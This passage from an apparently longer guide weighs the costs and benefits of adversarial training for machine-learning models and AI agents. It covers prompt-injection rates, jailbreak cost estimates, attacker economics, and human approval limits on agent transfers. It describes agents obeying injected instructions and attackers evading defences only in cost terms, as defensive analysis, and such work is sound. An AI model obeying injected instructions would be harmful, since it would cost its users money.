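Suppose an agent with 100 million users reads 20 billion web pages a year, and a tenth of the injections it encounters would cost a user $1,000 if it obeyed them. (These figures are invented.) It would encounter about 16,000 harmful injections a year. If it obeyed 1.1% of them, or 177, perfect protection would save only $177,000 a year. If it obeyed 8%, perfect protection would save $1.3 million. The savings from web pages alone would not justify the $20 million a year that the large developer in the earlier example spent on adversarial training.

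But attackers can also choose their victims and write to them. In Google's calendar test, with a warning already in the prompt, the strongest attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. If the training caused the whole difference, and each successful attack cost $1,000, the $20 million would be worth spending once attackers sent more than about 435,000 such messages a year, or one for every 230 users. If the training also made 10 million of 10 billion ordinary tasks fail, at a cost of 50 cents each, the threshold would rise to about 543,000. Spammers have sent millions of emails in a single campaign, so they could exceed either threshold.

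The developer has to pay for adversarial training every year. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection isn't a problem that a company solves once.

### Who should invest

Raff and colleagues recommend investing in robustness to institutions that

- offer attackers a high reward, such as banks,
- supply models that other companies build into their products, or
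- belong to a government or sell to one.

The formula may explain why these groups stand out. A bank has a high c_a. A supplier can spread one premium over all its customers' predictions, and attackers can often study its model directly, which raises s₀. Governments face attacks from other states, which have the resources to try many methods at once, so cheaper controls may leave more attacks for adversarial training to stop.

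Such an institution should first list its models and the plausible attacks on each, then harden only the models at greatest risk. Raff and colleagues say that defences using knowledge of the particular problem can be stronger and cheaper than general ones. Other companies should keep robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model may become the easiest option once they have blocked the easier attacks.

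Even when c_a is high, adversarial training isn't worth its expense if it stops few attacks. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) tested models that predict which borrowers will default. The ordinary model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random reliable borrower about 73.5% of the time, and the PGD attack reduced this to 65.8%. After adversarial training, the figures were 74.3% without the attack and 66.6% under it, so the training recovered only about a tenth of the original drop. It also brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the actual default rates, which helps a bank decide how much capital to set aside. But a bank that mainly wants to stop borrowers from manipulating the ranking would gain little from it.

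### If attackers change their behaviour

The formula treats p as fixed, but criminals may attack less often when attacks fail more often. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, an attacker gains R from a success, loses F from a failure and pays O for each attempt. Attacking is profitable only if the success rate exceeds

$$\frac{O + F}{R + F}$$

Suppose a thief gains $500 from each successful attack and pays $5 per attempt. If failure costs him nothing else, he continues as long as more than 1% of attempts succeed, so reducing his success rate from 80% to 30% won't deter him. If each failure also costs him $250, perhaps because the company closes an account he paid for, the threshold rises to 34%, so he gives up at a 30% success rate. The payment company then avoids all 800 successful attacks rather than 500 of them. At a loss of 2 points, the benefit before the premium rises from $50,020 to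 about $200,000.

Samsinger and colleagues expect the penalty for a failed attack to be close to zero in practice, which would mean that attackers always attack. But a company can raise that penalty by detecting failed attempts and acting on them, which may make adversarial training worth its cost when it wasn't before.

Attackers can also switch to changes that the training didn't cover. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) found that more accurate detectors were typically no harder to evade as long as cheap changes to a phishing page remained available. The cheapest change set the cost of evasion for every type of model tested. If the payment company's attackers adapt and their success rate climbs from 30% back to 50%, the $50,020 benefit becomes a loss of about $50,000. The company should therefore use the success rate of adaptive attacks as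 s₁.

Adversarial training can also account for an attacker's motives. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes training against an attacker who spends more on the examples that would earn him more. For a payment model, this means concentrating on large frauds and ignoring changes that would cost a thief more than he could steal.

### If nobody knows the attack rate

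The payment company can find its break-even point without knowing p. With a loss of 2 points and a premium of $64,000, the benefits of adversarial training exceed its cost if the company faces more than about 1,056 attacks a year.

The factory needed only 80 checks to rule out its threshold, but the payment company would need about 28,000 checks that found no attacks. At two minutes each, those would take nearly 950 hours. The company would do better to count the frauds that customers report, since successful attacks on payments cost someone money.

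If the range stays wide, the company can compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose it expects between 100 and 4,000 attacks a year, with the upper limit set by how many stolen cards criminals could afford, since each attempt needs one. If the company pays for training and only 100 attacks come, it loses about $239,000. If it doesn't pay and 4,000 come, it misses a gain of about $736,000. Considering only these two possibilities, it should pay if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance of 4,000 attacks.

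The monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) includes the attacker's budget in a formal version of this worst-case reasoning. The defender plans for the worst distribution of losses the attacker could cause, but the attacker has to spend more to push that distribution further from the expected one, so the defender doesn't prepare for attacks that nobody could afford.

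Attack rates can also change quickly. Google scanned successive copies of a large web archive and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the number would triple in a year. Most of the attempts were crude, and few aimed to steal data. But Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. An agent developer should therefore recalculate the costs and benefits more often than once a year.

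### Rare catastrophes

Many small losses and one rare, huge loss can have the same average. Suppose the payment company hardens its model so well that, on average, only 2% of the year's 1,000 attacks succeed. If attacks succeed independently, the company loses about $10,000 in a typical year. But the 2% could instead be the yearly chance that somebody finds a method that works every time. The average loss is still $10,000 a year, but the company loses $500,000 in a year when somebody finds the method, and more if other criminals copy it.

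Language models face this second kind of risk, because one jailbreak can work on many requests. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak. Dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found would be misleading, since hundreds of them may be minor variants of one discovery. A developer worried about catastrophe learns more from a rise in the cost of the first success than from a fall in the average success rate.

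A company can add the risk of a catastrophe to the formula as a separate term. If an agent has a 0.4% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and adversarial training halves that chance, the training prevents an average of $100,000 in losses a year.

However, the company would still face a one-in-500 chance of that loss every year. If it could instead prevent the agent from moving more than $1 million without a person's approval, the largest loss from an unapproved transfer would fall by 98%, no matter how easily attackers could fool the model. The risk of a catastrophe is a stronger reason for adversarial training when no such limit is possible. For example, if a model reveals how to make a weapon, nobody can take the answer back.
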